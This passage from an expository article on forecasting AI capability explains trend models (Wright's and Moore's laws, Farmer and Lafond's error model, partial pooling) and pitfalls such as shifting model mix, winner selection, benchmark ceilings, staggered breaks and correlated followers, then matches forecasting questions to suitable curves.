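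Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was close behind. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a rule that combined the two. It fitted past data well, but its extra flexibility had mostly captured noise, and its errors on new data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas. To measure this, they used partial pooling, which described how technologies deviate from the average with three numbers instead of two for each technology (124 in total). If AI developers differ in the same way, a forecaster gains more from knowing which developers are hard to predict than from finding a better formula.

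The two laws perform almost equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. When cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with m = w × g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

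In AI, trends by date and trends by compute are probably linked in a similar way. As long as a developer's compute grows steadily, both give much the same forecast. The forecasts diverge when that growth changes, for example because export controls cut off a company's chips. A trend by date would then still predict progress at the earlier rate, although the main cause of progress had weakened.

The agreement between rules may not extend to countries. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the rules to 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017, and the results varied widely. A rule based on annual output implied that technological knowledge doubles in a little over five years. Under Wright's law, slow learning delayed the doubling by 18 years.

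### Separate trends with shared margins of error

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is more precise about what technologies share. It gives each technology its own rate of improvement and its own volatility, but assumes that forecast errors grow in the same way for all of them. The rates varied widely. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% a year and that of solar modules by about 10%, while some chemicals and household appliances improved by only 1% or 2%.

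Their forecasting method starts from the latest cost and extends the average yearly change of recent years. Costs are in logarithms, and each year's surprise permanently shifts the starting point for the next. In the simplest version, the expected squared error τ years ahead (τ here is a length of time) is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future surprises and the second from error in the estimated trend. The two are equal when τ equals m. Beyond that point, the forecast suffers more from a wrong slope than from new surprises. For a developer with 18 months of steady progress, this suggests that uncertainty about the slope will dominate any forecast more than 18 months ahead.

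Farmer and Lafond also allowed part of one year's surprise to carry over into the next. Most of their series were too short to measure this carry-over, and the separate estimates ranged from −1 to 1, so they used one value, 0.63, for every technology. They thought the true values probably differed but judged that a slightly wrong shared value would do less harm than dozens of very noisy ones.

They tested the method on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast was for up to 20 years ahead and used only six years of data. After rescaling for volatility and horizon, the errors for all the technologies followed nearly the same distribution. The test was not fully independent, because they had chosen 0.63 to match the size of these same errors. But that single number matched how the errors grew over 20 horizons, which it could easily have failed to do.

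The choice of sample also makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known which technologies to remove. Their error margins are therefore most reliable for technologies that there is already good reason to expect will keep improving.

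Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, so forecasts for a fast-moving field like AI need wide margins. Past errors don't suggest a standard correction, because they have gone in both directions. At long horizons, the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied improved slightly more slowly than forecast, but *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which every method predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

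A comparable method for AI would fit a separate slope for each developer, pulling it toward the group average if the developer's record is short. It would estimate the margin of error from the errors in past forecasts for all developers. This is safer than assuming that all developers improve at the same rate.

### A changing mix of models

A trend in the average model can be wrong for every group that makes up the average. Suppose American models score 130 + 15t on some index and Chinese models score 120 + 15t, with t in years. If s is the Chinese share of releases, the average is

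130 + 15t − 10s

If the Chinese share rises from 10% to 60% in two years, the average rises from 129 to 154, or 12.5 points a year, even though both countries gain 15 points a year. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that progress had slowed by a sixth.

The error carries into the forecast. Extending the average for another two years gives 179. If the Chinese share stays at 60%, the real average will be 184, and progress will seem to have accelerated. The Chinese share can't keep rising at the same rate, since it would pass 100% within another two years.

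This problem is easy to detect because the slope for all models together is lower than the slope for either country. Recalculating the average with fixed shares removes it. The same problem can arise within one country if companies start releasing more small, cheap models alongside their flagships. It can also arise in data on AI use if a new edition covers countries or services that earlier editions missed.

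### Picking the winners

The frontier is the maximum across developers, so it can rise faster than the typical developer. Forecasters can also go wrong by picking the fastest developer and extending its line. Suppose eight labs have the same true slope, and each has eight quarterly releases with a scatter of 2 points. On average, the lab that looks fastest will seem to gain 1.8 points a year more than it really does, purely by chance.

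A forecaster can check for this by re-estimating the slope using only releases that came out after they chose the lab. If luck explains much of the lab's lead, the new slope will tend to fall back towards the average. An earlier warning is a slope that changes a lot when one model is left out, as Anthropic's did in scaling01's analysis. Partial pooling reduces the problem because it pulls the most extreme and least certain slopes furthest towards the average, but it can't correct for labs that gave up and are missing from the data.

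### Scores that run out of room

On a test with a maximum score, a shared straight line can be wrong in opposite directions for the leader and the follower. For example, the leader might score 90% and the follower 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 in Epoch's formula. If both gain 14 ECI points over the next year, the leader's score rises 7 percentage points to 97%, and the follower's rises 30 percentage points to 80%. A line with their average gain of 19 percentage points would put the leader at an impossible 109% and the follower at 69%.

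In log-odds, both models gain 1.4, so a shared slope fits both exactly. If a gap is closing in percentage points but steady in log-odds or months, it is closing because scores are nearing their ceiling. Log-odds stop helping once a model answers nearly every question correctly, since a few faulty questions can then determine the result.

Benchmarks can reach their ceilings within the span of an ordinary forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A five-year forecast based on one benchmark will therefore usually extend beyond the point at which that benchmark saturates.

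### A break that arrives at different times

When developers adopt a new method one after another, a pooled trend makes their separate jumps look like fast, steady growth. Suppose three labs each gain 14 points a year, plus a one-off 7 points on adopting the new method. The first adopts it in January, the second in May and the third in July. Over those six months, their average rises by 14 points, 7 from ordinary progress and 7 from the jumps. That is a rate of 28 points a year, and a forecaster who extended it for another year would be 14 points too high.

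The staggered arrival of reasoning models at OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic looked much like this. Late adopters fall below the shared line and then jump. Plotting scores by months since adoption, instead of by date, aligns the jumps.

Farmer and Lafond didn't model such breaks separately. Their data contain several, which widened the errors they measured but weren't large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. Margins based on past errors therefore allow for ordinary breaks, but they offer less protection if a forecaster estimates the trend while a new method is spreading.

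### Followers that depend on leaders

Eight developers provide much less than eight independent pieces of evidence if they copy the same leader. Suppose the errors in n developers' estimated slopes all have a correlation of ρ with one another. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent developers. With eight developers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.8. The close agreement between many companies' slopes may be partly a single result seen several times.

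When followers depend on a leader, they move above or below trend some months after the leader does, but their deviations don't predict the leader's. A shared curve with a delay then forecasts well as long as the leader keeps advancing and the followers keep their access to its methods, outputs and chips. Past scores can't be used to predict a change in that access.

Dependence also changes the odds of overtaking. Farmer and Lafond calculated the chance that one technology will be cheaper than another at a given date, which is more informative than the date on which two trend lines cross. For AI, the chance that a follower is ahead is

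Φ(D / σ)

where D is its expected lead in points (negative if it is behind), σ is the standard deviation of the error in that lead, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a follower is 6 points behind and gains 15.5 points a year, compared with the leader's 14. After a year, it should still be 4.5 points behind. If each forecast's error has a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors are independent, as Farmer and Lafond assumed for technologies, the error in the predicted gap has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and the follower has a 14% chance of being ahead. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both companies depend on the same advances, that standard deviation is 3 points and the chance falls to 7%. In both cases, the lines cross after four years, when the chance is 50%.

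### What published forecasts assume about everyone else

Many well-known AI forecasts concern only the leader. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario AI 2027, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", a coding system that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group's original model based the date on METR's time horizons. Because the milestone is defined by the leading company, anyone who wants a date for a Chinese or European developer has to add a delay.

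AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* makes explicit assumptions about followers. It expects the leading companies' shares of world AI compute to roughly triple, and the leader's own compute to grow 3.4-fold a year through December 2027. That annual growth is the product of about 2.25-fold growth in the world total and 1.5-fold growth in the leader's share. It assumes China keeps about 12% of the world total but gradually combines it in one national project.

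These assumptions affect the lag in opposite ways, and a single world curve would hide both effects. If the leader's compute grows 1.5 times as fast as a follower's and methods become three times as efficient each year, the follower's lag grows by about two months a year. But if China's largest developer started with a third of the country's compute and then got all of it, its lag would shrink once, by nearly six months.

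How concentrated compute becomes is therefore an important input. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest probably includes compute used by smaller language-model companies and compute used to run open-weight models. This estimate doesn't contradict AI 2027's forecast.

The *Compute Forecast* for Europe 2031, another scenario, draws heavily on AI 2027's projection of world compute and then estimates each region's share. If the world total is half as large as expected, every region's forecast will be too high by a factor of two, although their relative shares of compute could still be right. Forecasting each region from its own data centre projects would avoid that shared error but add many separate ones.

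Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The forecasts came from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute. The researchers assumed that current trends in investment and improvement will largely continue, and they did not compare the capabilities of different countries.

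Forecasts of AI capability and use can differ by decades. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to deploy the technology, was 2116. Neither date is tied to a company or country. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which published its first results in November 2025, covers capability, adoption and impact, and its forecasts for each need separate curves.

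A frontier trend can predict when the first model will cross a compute threshold, but it can't predict how many will follow or where companies will release them. Regulators often need forecasts that cover the whole range of models. Epoch AI uses investment and the distribution of compute to predict how many notable models will reach each level of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes a similar forecast to 2028 for thresholds in European and American rules. It warns that its totals may be too high because neither set of rules would apply to a model available only in, say, China.

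### Choosing a curve for the question

The table matches common questions with the curves they need and the extra information that a forecaster has to supply.

| Question | Curve | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| When will any company first build a model with a given ability? | Frontier trend | The chance of a change in how developers build models |
| How good will one company's next flagship be? | Its latest score plus a partially pooled slope | Its likely release date |
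| When will followers match today's best model? | Forward-looking lag | Their future access to compute and to the leader's methods |
| How good will the average new model be? | A separate trend for each group | Each group's future share of releases |
| How many models will a regulation cover? | Distribution of models by compute | Where companies will offer them |
| How many people in one country will use AI? | A national adoption curve | A ceiling based on local conditions |
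| How many people worldwide will use AI? | The sum of national curves | Population and internet access |

A government preparing for the first model that can carry out a new kind of cyberattack can use the frontier trend without knowing which company will build that model. A business that depends on one supplier also needs to know how far that supplier is behind the frontier, because it may have to wait many months for the supplier to catch up.

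Network defenders have to prepare for the first follower, so they also need to know how closely the followers' delays are linked. Suppose five developers will each match the leader after seven months on average, with a standard deviation of two months. If their delays are independent, the first will arrive after 4.7 months on average. If they all depend on the same leak or published method, they will arrive closer together, and the first will take nearer to seven months. If the delays are independent and defenders plan for the average delay, the first follower will arrive, on average, more than two months before they are ready.

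Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should lead to a new plan. For a shared curve, one reasonable trigger would be two flagship models in a row missing the forecast by more than 4 points in the same direction. If the usual scatter is 2 points and the slope is well known, two such misses would rarely happen by chance. The forecaster should then check whether the test, the mix of models or the developer's access to compute has changed before fitting a new line.
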